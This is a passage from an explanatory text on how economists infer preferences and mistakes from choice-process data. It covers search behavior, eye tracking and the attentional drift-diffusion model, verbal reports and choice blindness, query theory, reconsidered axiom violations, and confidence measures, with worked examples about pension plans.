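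When the options are dollar amounts, alternative-based search requires each new selection to be worth at least as much as the last. Only 10 percent of rounds broke this rule, and 68 of the 76 students followed it more closely than 95 percent of simulated students who switched at random. With longer lists, students missed the best option more often but did not switch to worse options more often. So they mostly recognized a better option when they found it, but often stopped before finding the best. Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which students examine every option but miscalculate. The model needed very large errors, and even then it predicted better results in long and complex lists than students achieved. It also could not explain why nearly all switches were improvements.

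| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best, ordinary version | Missed the best, provisional choices | Reservation level, provisional choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

The researchers estimated one reservation level for each kind of list. Students kept searching below it and stopped above it in about 86 percent of observations with simple sums and 78 percent with complex ones, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had stopped arbitrarily. Some of this agreement arises because the researchers estimated the levels from the same data.

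The reservation level fell when the sums were harder and rose when the list was longer, so it is not a fixed taste. The first change makes sense, because searching takes more effort when the sums are harder, but the second is puzzling. In a simple model of optimal search, a person should stop when the expected gain from examining one more option no longer justifies the effort. For the amounts in this experiment, the expected gain at a reservation level of *R* dollars is roughly 4 × exp(−*R*/4). In the ordinary version, the estimated levels for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. These levels would be optimal if the effort of working out a sum were equivalent to losing 32 cents in the short list and 7 cents in the long one, although the sums were equally hard.

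Paying students for the option they had selected at a random moment gave them less reason to keep searching, which may be why they missed the best option more often than in the ordinary version. But students in the ordinary version also clicked on provisional choices, though nobody paid them to, and they switched to a worse option in only 8 percent of rounds. A pension provider might therefore learn something just by logging which boxes people tick and untick on its website.

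### What people looked at but never selected

Provisional choices reveal only some of the options a person examined. About half the students in the main experiment tended to work down the screen, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. The assumption that they had examined every option above their current selection failed in about 8 percent of cases with simple sums and about 42 percent with complex sums, because they had selected an option worth less than one higher up the screen. Scrolling past an option is therefore weak evidence that a person considered it.

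Eye tracking gives a fuller record of which items a person looked at. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) found that people were good at choosing the best of the items they saw, but looked at some regions of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. An analyst with this record has some reason to trust a person's ranking of the items she saw, but not to conclude that she rejected the items she didn't see.

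Web browsing records can show the same thing outside the laboratory. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, explains that people who satisfice should buy the last item they looked at unless they looked at everything. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, rejected the standard model of sequential search for online shoppers, because the way shoppers went back to earlier finds didn't fit it and the prices they had seen didn't affect whether they kept searching. A model in which shoppers decide in advance how many offers to compare fit the data better. The stopping rule from the laboratory may therefore not apply to shopping, but a log of visited pages still shows which offers a shopper could have compared.

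### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Even someone who looks at every option may look at one of them for longer. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, extended the drift-diffusion model to allow for this. The boundary is +1 for the left option and −1 for the right. Each millisecond, the running total of evidence changes by

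*d* × (*r*ₗ − *θ* × *r*ᵣ) + noise, while she looks left

−*d* × (*r*ᵣ − *θ* × *r*ₗ) + noise, while she looks right

Here *r*ₗ and *r*ᵣ are the values of the left and right options, and *d* sets the speed. The factor *θ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the value of the option she isn't looking at, which has no effect if *θ* is 0. If *θ* is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model is the ordinary one.

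In the experiment, 39 hungry students rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. The best estimate of *θ* for the group was 0.3, with *d* at 0.0002 and a noise standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, *θ* averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

Suppose Mira rates both snacks at 5 and spends 60 percent of her looking time on the left one. With the group estimates, the total drifts up by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 per millisecond while she looks left, and down by the same amount while she looks right. The average drift is 0.6 × 0.0007 − 0.4 × 0.0007 = 0.00014. If her eyes move back and forth often enough for the average to be a good guide, and since the noise has a variance of 0.0004, the chance that she takes the left snack is

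1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.00014 / 0.0004)) = 67%.

A logit model would imply that she prefers the left snack. If she looked at both equally, she would have to rate the left one about 1.1 points higher to choose it this often. The table gives her chance of choosing the left option for other pairs of equally good options.

| Her rating of both options | Looks left 50% of the time | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
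| 8 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| −5 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The effect of gaze grows with the value of the options, because *θ* multiplies value. It reverses when both options have negative values, because discounting then makes the option she isn't looking at seem less bad.

The students' choices fitted the first three rows in one respect, since they chose a snack more often the longer they looked at it. Liking does not fully explain this, because their first look was no more likely to land on the snack they liked more, and how much they liked a snack had little effect on how long each look lasted. Students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38. Krajbich and colleagues nevertheless say their evidence is not enough to establish that gaze causes choice.

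### Gaze and the weighting of probabilities

In choices between gambles, a person can also divide her attention between prizes and probabilities. Harrison and Swarthout (2019), in *Eye-tracking and economic theories of choice under risk*, added eye movements to a structural model, which has separate parameters for how people value money and how they treat probabilities. Many people behave as if they weight probabilities unevenly. One common formula gives a probability *p* the weight

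*w*(*p*) = exp(−*η* × (−log *p*)^*φ*).

If *η* and *φ* are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If *φ* falls to 0.7 and *η* stays at 1, a 10 percent chance counts as 17 percent and a 90 percent chance as 81 percent. An analyst can let *φ* depend on the share of time a person spends looking at the probabilities, and then test whether the model fits that person's choices better.

Harrison and Swarthout found that where people looked was significantly related to the extent and nature of their probability weighting. When the researchers instead assumed that people weight probabilities correctly, they couldn't estimate any effect of gaze on the remaining parameter, which describes how people value money.

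They also found that decision time could not replace eye tracking. This makes sense because two people can both take five seconds to decide, even if one studies the probabilities and the other looks only at the prizes.

If someone overweights a small chance because she barely glanced at it, an insurance regulator might want to discount the overweighting while respecting her attitude to money. But the gaze data don't prove that looking longer would have changed her weighting. Harrison and Swarthout accept a referee's point that getting people to look at gambles as expected-utility maximizers do would not necessarily make them choose like expected-utility maximizers.

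The order of eye movements may also show whether people form an overall value for each option. Arieli, Ben-Ami and Rubinstein (2011), in *Tracking Decision Makers under Uncertainty*, used eye tracking to distinguish people who evaluate each gamble as a whole from people who compare prizes with prizes and probabilities with probabilities. Evaluating each gamble as a whole fits theories in which people maximize a utility function. Comparing prizes and probabilities separately could reflect rules that assign no overall value to a gamble.

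### Whether gaze shapes a choice or follows it

Looking at an option may lead people to choose it, or they may look at it because they are already about to choose it. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, found that eye movements varied little during a choice, except that people looked more and more at the gamble they went on to choose. This increase is consistent with both explanations.

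Experiments that manipulate gaze provide better evidence. They show one option for longer, draw attention to it with a cue, or end the trial when the person has looked at it for long enough. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) manipulated attention to test whether it raises an option's value, and choices shifted towards the option that received more attention. But the effects of such manipulations are small. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin found that they typically move choices by two to four percentage points from an even split. If *θ* is 0.3, a three-point effect for Mira, whose snacks are both worth 5, would mean that the manipulation raised the left snack's share of her looking time from 50 to only about 52 percent. Either manipulations barely change where people look, or a *θ* of 0.3 exaggerates the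 effect of gaze.

In *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested the reversal in the last row of the table. In two experiments, 72 and 50 people chose between two lotteries that could only win them money or two that could only lose them money. Under the attentional model, people choosing between losses should favor the lottery they looked at less. Instead, they favored the one they looked at longer and the one they looked at last, and both tendencies were about as strong as for gains.

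Eum and colleagues rule out any model in which gaze multiplies the raw value of a loss. They propose that people measure value from the worst option in the setting:

normalized value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

If the lotteries in a block are worth between −$5.50 and −$4.50, one worth −$5 has a normalized value of 0.5. All values are then zero or higher, so discounting the other lottery always helps the one a person is looking at. Decision times support this idea. In both experiments, people decided faster when both lotteries were less bad, whereas they should have decided more slowly if gaze multiplied raw losses. Gaze may also add a fixed push towards whichever lottery a person is looking at, regardless of its value. Models with this push fitted most people best in the first experiment, but a model without it did in the second. In a model with both the push and the discount, *θ*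 averaged between 0.72 and 0.83. That is a weaker discount than in the snack experiment, partly because the push accounts for some of the effect of gaze.

Another recent proposal is that some of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. Eyes move faster than hands, so a person who has made up her mind may look at her choice before she presses the key. The evidence for this is partly that some predictions of the attentional model fail. Under that model, the last look should predict choice better when both snacks are highly rated, as the table implies, but in food-choice data it doesn't. People who pick the snack they rated lower should also have looked at it for an unusually long time, since gaze had to overcome its lower value. But the gap in looking time between the chosen and rejected snacks is about the same as when they pick the higher-rated one. People also continue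 to shift their gaze to the chosen snack just after pressing the key.

Such a model easily explains why losses don't reverse the effect, because people can look at what they have already chosen whether it is good or bad. Eum and colleagues reply that the model fits less well with their finding that looking time over the whole trial predicts choice, but this reply is incomplete because total looking time includes the last look. Still, gaze after the decision can't be the whole explanation. In the original snack data, a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it even when they then looked at the other one, and the total difference in looking time predicts choice better than a purely post-decision model allows. Brain imaging also suggests that gaze affects the choice before it is made. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports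 that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in the frontal cortex.

Gaze seems to have a modest effect on choice, and models that don't account for late looks made after the decision seem to overstate it. In Eum's second experiment, for example, people looked longer at the right-hand lottery overall but did not choose it noticeably more often.

### What a planner should infer

Suppose a planner, such as the pension regulator, has a record of what each worker looked at. If a worker chose D and never looked at E, her choice is not evidence that she prefers D to E, whether or not gaze affects choices between options that people have seen. But she might still prefer D. On Bernheim's definition, her choice is a mistake only if she would take E once she knew what it offered, so the planner has to show her E to find out.

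The inference is harder when she looked at both plans but spent longer on one. Suppose Mira rates the left snack at 5 and the right one at 5.5, and again spends 60 percent of her looking time on the left. Under the group estimates, she takes the left snack 60 percent of the time, but would take it only 42 percent of the time if she looked at both equally. A planner who goes by her choices would therefore give her the left snack, while one who corrects for gaze would give her the one on the right.

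The correction assumes that she should have looked at both plans equally. That may be reasonable for a choice between snacks, but a worker may look longer at plan E because its description is longer, or because she already knows plan D. She may also reject E after a glance because its fee is more than she will pay. *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement* (Yang, Toubia and De Jong, 2015) models people as looking for information that will help them choose well. To the extent that they do, looking time partly reflects what they want, and a correction that equalizes it discards evidence about their preferences.

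Layout is a clearer case for correction. *The eyes have it*, by Ryan, Krucien and Hermens, tracked the eyes of 58 people choosing between health programs. The participants looked 16 percent longer at the features of the left-hand program than at those of the right-hand one, and 30 percent longer at the top two features than at those in the middle. If Mira rated two snacks at 5 each and looked 16 percent longer at the left one, the model implies that she would choose it 56 percent of the time, a lean that few people would call a preference. Ryan and colleagues suggest randomizing the order of options and features, which balances the effect across many people but doesn't remove it from any one person's choice.

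A planner has to decide which causes of attention are legitimate before it can remove the effect of layout and keep the effect of the person's interest. An eye tracker records only where she looked, so the planner needs a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, about where she should have looked. The discount *θ* requires one too, because giving less weight to an option she isn't looking at could be an error or reasonable caution about something she hasn't checked. The planner also needs the right model of how gaze affects choice. When someone chooses between two unpleasant medical treatments, the original attentional model implies that looking longer at a treatment counts against it, while Eum's results suggest that it counts in the treatment's favor.

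A planner can avoid some of these judgments by collecting new choices instead of correcting old ones. The planner can vary which plan a worker sees first and how long each stays on the screen. If the worker reads both plans and still picks D every time, the planner doesn't need to decide how the worker should have divided her attention. But if her choice changes with the presentation, the planner still has to decide which presentation was fair.

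## Asking people for their reasons

An eye tracker can show that a worker spent twice as long looking at plan E as at plan D, but not whether E attracted or confused her. Researchers can ask her, but her answer helps only under the linking assumption that she is remembering what went through her mind rather than guessing. How safe this assumption is depends on what people are asked to do and when.

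| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Says whatever crosses her mind while deciding | Leaves out steps too fast or habitual to notice |
| Thought listing | Types her considerations one at a time, in order | Writing can make people censor their thoughts |
| Explaining afterwards | Answers "Why did you choose that?" | Invites a plausible guess |
| Reconsidering | Sees that two of her choices conflict and may change either | She may revise just to look consistent |

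### People who couldn't name what moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the process that produces a choice. When asked for their reasons, people instead use a theory about what usually causes such choices, and their answer is right when that theory happens to be right.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

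In another study, 152 students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the rated emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. This is the best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because people who had reacted to the description seem to have known no more about its effect than outsiders could guess.

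Stated reasons can even reverse cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating, so their opinion of the man must have affected their opinion of the accent. But students who saw the cold version claimed that the accent had made them like him less. A worker who complains about plan E's confusing fees may likewise have disliked the plan before forming an opinion of its fees.

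Some of the studies prove less than they seem to. In one, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the share who gave the expected answer (Tide, in the detergent test) from 10 to 20 percent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide." But half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so many of these reasons may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influence they planted may have been only one of several causes, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

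### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists had lumped together good and bad ways of asking. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, and she can report these accurately while they are there. Some pass into long-term memory, and she can retrieve them later, but with gaps and errors. Steps that have become automatic never enter short-term memory, so she can't report them. If a researcher asks about something she never attended to, she has to infer an answer.

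This model implies that thinking aloud is better than explaining. Putting a current thought into words may slow a person down a little but shouldn't change what she thinks next. Explaining it makes her look for connections she wouldn't otherwise have considered. The model also implies that open questions are better than closed ones. If an interviewer asks the worker whether she compared the fees, she can easily say yes without remembering anything. It is better to ask what she compared, and better still if she remarks unprompted, while reading, that E's fee is twice D's.

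Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed fail these tests. In one, people who had taken a pill that supposedly caused palpitations tolerated four times as much electric shock as others. The experimenter then told each of them that he had tolerated more shock than average and asked why. They could not have answered from memory, because none of them had compared himself with the other group during the shocks. Asking readers how a story would have felt without one passage has the same flaw.

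The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and they typically thought within 45 seconds of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. The others described a sudden idea, so the hint may have passed through short-term memory too briefly to be remembered. This explanation accounts less well for the people who first saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

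Ericsson and Simon's case is stronger for reports that people give during a task. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort cards into two piles while stating the rule they were using. People placed about 72 percent of the cards correctly but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule on only 48 percent of trials. Guessing could explain this gap, which seemed to show that people knew more than they could put into words. Someone who doesn't know the rule still picks the right pile half the time, so people who knew it on 44 percent of trials and guessed on the rest would get 0.44 + 0.56 / 2 = 72 percent right, and 44 is close to 48. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where their stated rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

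Sorting cards by a rule is an unusually favorable case because people consciously hold the rule in mind, which may not be true of a preference for one snack over another. The model also implies that thinking aloud will miss many choice distortions, because a tendency to refuse gambles or a habit of taking the right-most item can affect a choice without entering short-term memory. So a worker who talks about E's fees while choosing has considered them, but the default may have influenced her even if she never mentions it.

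Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they currently feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon say people can report roughly the same things.

Economists have begun to use these methods. Cooper, Krajbich and Noussair (2019), in *Choice-Process Data in Experimental Economics*, cite work by Monica Capra in which thinking aloud did not affect individuals' decisions. They also recommend recording the chat between teammates who must decide together, because people who are trying to persuade each other give their reasons without prompting. But teams may decide differently from individuals.

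### Justifying a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's reasons were wrong, but rarely that a particular person's were. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it.

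Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including participants who mentioned a swap only in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26 percent. Swaps were no easier to notice when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". According to BPS Research Digest, Johansson believes the interviews ruled out politeness as the explanation.

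Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found that people explained the swapped-in faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had chosen. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, so these can't have been reasons for the original choice. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they must have kept some memory of the original choice. Many explanations were too vague to fit one face better than the other.

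Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they say no experimental program had taken up. The results also complicate Ericsson and Simon's advice, because they show that asking for reasons immediately is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. But the experimenter asked while the participant was looking at the wrong face, which encourages a description of that face. If participants had thought aloud before pointing, the later switch of faces could not have affected the record of what they said.

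The experiment is also limited as evidence about preferences, because two faces can look very different and still be about equally attractive. A person who barely preferred one has little reason to protest when she gets the other, so failing to notice a swap may partly reflect a weak preference. Testing whether people miss fewer swaps after quick choices would help to check this, since quick choices tend to come from stronger preferences.

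The false feedback can itself have lasting effects. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that when people reached an outcome they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it with very high confidence, and that this changed their later preferences.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Even honest reflection can change a preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analyzed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

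Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises do harm in different ways. People who analyze their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what they care about most. People who rate every attribute end up with more moderate opinions, so the options seem more alike. An analyst using a logit model would infer that the second group had weaker preferences, although only the instructions differed.

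Expert opinion is a questionable benchmark, because a student may like a jam that experts don't. A later study (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) used people's own satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had thought about their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues accept that reflection could make attitudes better informed, but they assume that people often choose well enough without being asked to reflect.

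These results fit Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. They also matter for Bernheim's approach, because a pension form that makes workers justify their choice can influence what they choose. A worker might switch from E to D because D's low fee is easier to write down than her sense that E suits her.

### The order of thoughts

People who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much to give it up as other people would accept instead of receiving one. Economists call this the endowment effect and usually attribute it to loss aversion. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) offers an explanation based on memory, called query theory, in which people work out what a mug is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. An owner first asks why she should keep the mug, then why she might prefer the money. Someone choosing between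 a mug and money asks in the opposite order. Answering the first question makes it harder to retrieve answers to the second, so the owner and the chooser end up with different considerations in mind.

Thought listing makes this testable. As people consider the offer, they type each thought separately, and researchers then sort the thoughts by which side they favor. A common score for their order, applied to pension plans, is

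2 × (median position of reasons for E − median position of reasons for D) / number of reasons.

Suppose a worker lists two reasons for D, then one for E, one for D and one for E. Her reasons for D are in positions 1, 2 and 4, with a median of 2, and her reasons for E are in positions 3 and 5, with a median of 4. The score is 2 × (4 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. It would be 1 if all her reasons for D came first and −1 if all her reasons for E did.

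Johnson and colleagues found that owners and choosers listed different thoughts in a different order, and that the thoughts predicted the prices people set. This correlation doesn't show that the thoughts caused the prices. People's valuations may have shaped their lists, since someone who already loves her mug will think of its merits first. So the researchers also controlled the order. When owners started with reasons to give up the mug and choosers started with reasons to want it, the endowment effect disappeared. The researchers also produced a similar price gap between people who didn't own the mug, by changing only which question came first.

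The reversal shows that the order of thoughts can change a valuation. It is weaker evidence that order explains the endowment effect when nobody gives instructions, because Wilson and Schooler's results suggest that any request for reasons can change preferences. The natural lists strengthen the case, since owners and choosers differed in the predicted way without being told which thoughts to list first.

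Query theory also applies to defaults. In 2011, Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and co-workers made either a cheap, inefficient light bulb or an expensive, efficient one the default. The default affected which thoughts came first, and changing the order of the questions reduced the default's effect on choice.

Query theory gives a third explanation, besides inattention and inertia, for why workers stay in plan D. Asking workers to think aloud could help to separate the three. A worker who never read the form will have nothing specific to say about E. One held back by inertia might praise E but complain about the paperwork. Under query theory, a worker reads about both plans, dwells on the merits of D and sincerely concludes that it is better. The researcher has to collect these thoughts before the worker chooses, because the choice-blindness results suggest that afterwards the worker could defend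 D just as fluently whichever explanation was true.

If she picks whichever plan she thinks about first, an analyst still has to decide which choice to count. Bernheim's definition of a mistake helps somewhat. If thinking about D made her forget a fee she had read about, she misunderstood her options, much as Norma did when she forgot about the pears. The analyst could show her the reasons she listed under both orders and let her choose again. If she remembered everything but weighed it differently, there may be no mistake to correct.

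### Turning words into data

Classifying what people say takes a lot of work, and Cooper and colleagues list the difficulty of quantifying it among the reasons economists have been slow to use such records. Language models now do some of this work. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played a game of making 24 from four numbers. Software transcribed each recording and mapped the steps the person had tried. Its agreement with human coders was moderate. Arithmetic steps are also easier to identify than reasons for liking a pension plan, where a single remark can count both for and against the plan.

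Moderate accuracy can be enough to describe a group. Suppose 20 percent of workers mention that they didn't read the form. A language model catches 90 percent of these remarks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other workers. It will report

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

A researcher who measures both error rates on a hand-coded sample can recover the true share, since (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2. But this doesn't correct the individual labels. Of every 26 workers the model flags, 8 never made such a remark, so a pension provider that discarded the choices of flagged workers would often discard the choices of workers who were flagged by mistake.

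### Reconsidering a choice that breaks a rule

A researcher can show people that their choices conflict with a principle they accept and see what they change, instead of asking for their reasons. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students, and six axioms (basic rules) of decision theory. One rule is that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice among the rest. Participants first decided whether to let each rule determine some of their later choices, with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

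For example, a participant might choose a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. If the $7 lottery were removed, she might choose the 40 percent chance of $6 instead. The choices alone don't show which of the two she would stand by.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each rule, such as "If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A," to check whether people would accept any rule a researcher offered. Participants adopted the real rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent. Yet those who adopted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, about as often as those who didn't adopt it (24 percent). When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left both unchanged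 in 37 percent.

| Rule | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Changed them to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Preferring A to B and B to C means choosing A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Take the lottery with better chances of higher prizes | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |
| Mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
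| Swapping a part that both options share changes nothing | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Choose the same way every time | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the revised lottery choices as mistakes. The last column of the table gives a reason for caution, since some people revised sensible choices to fit an absurd rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data rule by rule and found good evidence for only the first two rules in the table that people treat violations as mistakes. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the first rule, and confirmed the result with smaller effects. Evidence is lacking for the other rules partly because so few people adopted the reversed versions. This left seven or eight conflicts to compare against, too few to detect anything but a huge difference.

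The rule about mixing lotteries has had a better test. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their lottery choices to fit this rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse also in 31 percent. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their lotteries as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some of these revisions look more like people deferring to a rule than recognizing an error. Bayle and colleagues also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept breaking this rule after reading the standard arguments for it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), both approaches involve some kind of education or "preaching".

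Leaving a conflict alone doesn't prove that the original choices were deliberate either. Ninety percent of participants chose the rule about better chances of higher prizes, making it the most popular of the six, yet people left almost half of its violations unchanged. Few people would knowingly turn down better odds, so many probably didn't see how the rule applied. Fatigue may also have contributed. People left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 percent at the last, though this difference could be due to chance.

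Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure for hypothetical retirement investments. They treat the reconsidered choices as a better guide to how much risk people should take. This is reasonable if the first choices came from a misunderstanding, but revising or regretting a choice isn't enough to show that there was one. A worker who says she misread a table of returns has identified a misunderstanding, but one who says only that she would like to be consistent may have understood both choices and now be giving up a real preference to make them consistent.

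Her own account of what she originally wanted may not settle this. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, a persuasive fellow student who was working for the researchers argued against whatever view they held. Most of those who had favored busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked for their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers, these students remembered having opposed busing all along.

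## Asking people whether they understood and how sure they are

People often can't reconstruct why they chose something, but an analyst can ask the pension worker questions that don't require her to explain her choice, such as what fee plan E charges and how sure she is that she picked the better plan. The first question has a correct answer. Her answer to either question might give the analyst grounds for excluding her choice from the welfare-relevant domain.

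Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested both kinds of question, along with a third method that looks for the same behavior in a task with a known right answer. Their seven experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They looked for improvable choices, meaning choices that a helper with the same information and aims as the person, but perfect reasoning, would make differently. Not every improvable choice is a mistake. A worker who accepts the default plan to save an afternoon of reading may have used her time well, but a helper who reads the forms for thousands of workers could still find her a better plan.

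### Three ways to flag a choice

Bernheim and colleagues describe the best decision as the option *x*, from a set of options *X*, that maximizes

*u*(*F*(*x*)).

Here *F*(*x*) gives the possible consequences of *x* and their probabilities, and *u* ranks these by what the person cares about. She can misunderstand the problem, either by overlooking some options or being wrong about their consequences. She can also understand it perfectly and still fail to find the best option, perhaps because she took a shortcut.

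A comprehension check detects only misunderstandings of facts the analyst thought to ask about. A confidence rating could reveal any weakness in a decision, as long as the person is aware of it. Pattern matching works even when the person is unaware of the weakness. The analyst designs a second task that resembles the first but has a right answer. If the same odd pattern of choices appears in both tasks, the analyst infers that it is an error in both.

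Analysts use these methods only to exclude choices, so passing a test doesn't prove that a choice was sound. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry more about excluding sound choices than about missing distorted ones. Another test may catch a missed error, but excluding a sound choice discards good evidence of what the person wants.

### The case for confidence and the case for matching

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which option is best for her, given her preferences and what she knows when she chooses. They measure it by asking how certain she is, in percent, that she made her best decision. According to their summary in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), the main finding of this research is that people who are less certain respond less to things that should affect their decisions.

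This insensitivity can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose someone isn't sure what a chance of winning $100 is worth to her, so she gives her calculation of its expected value a weight of 0.8 and a default guess of $50 a weight of 0.2. She values a 10 percent chance at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = $18 and a 90 percent chance at $82. An analyst would conclude that she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, although she has no such preference. If people who report more uncertainty show more of this pattern, that is some evidence that it comes from difficulty in deciding.

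The best-known case for pattern matching is Oprea's (2024) *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter opened every box and paid the average, here $22.50. The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is an error.

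In the main experiment, with 184 people, the errors in valuing mirrors closely resembled the usual behavior with lotteries. People undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse with losses. This fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong, although nobody who chose sensibly could lose money on a mirror. People who deviated more in one version also tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of this behavior occurs because complicated things are difficult to value, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

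### One set of tasks, three verdicts

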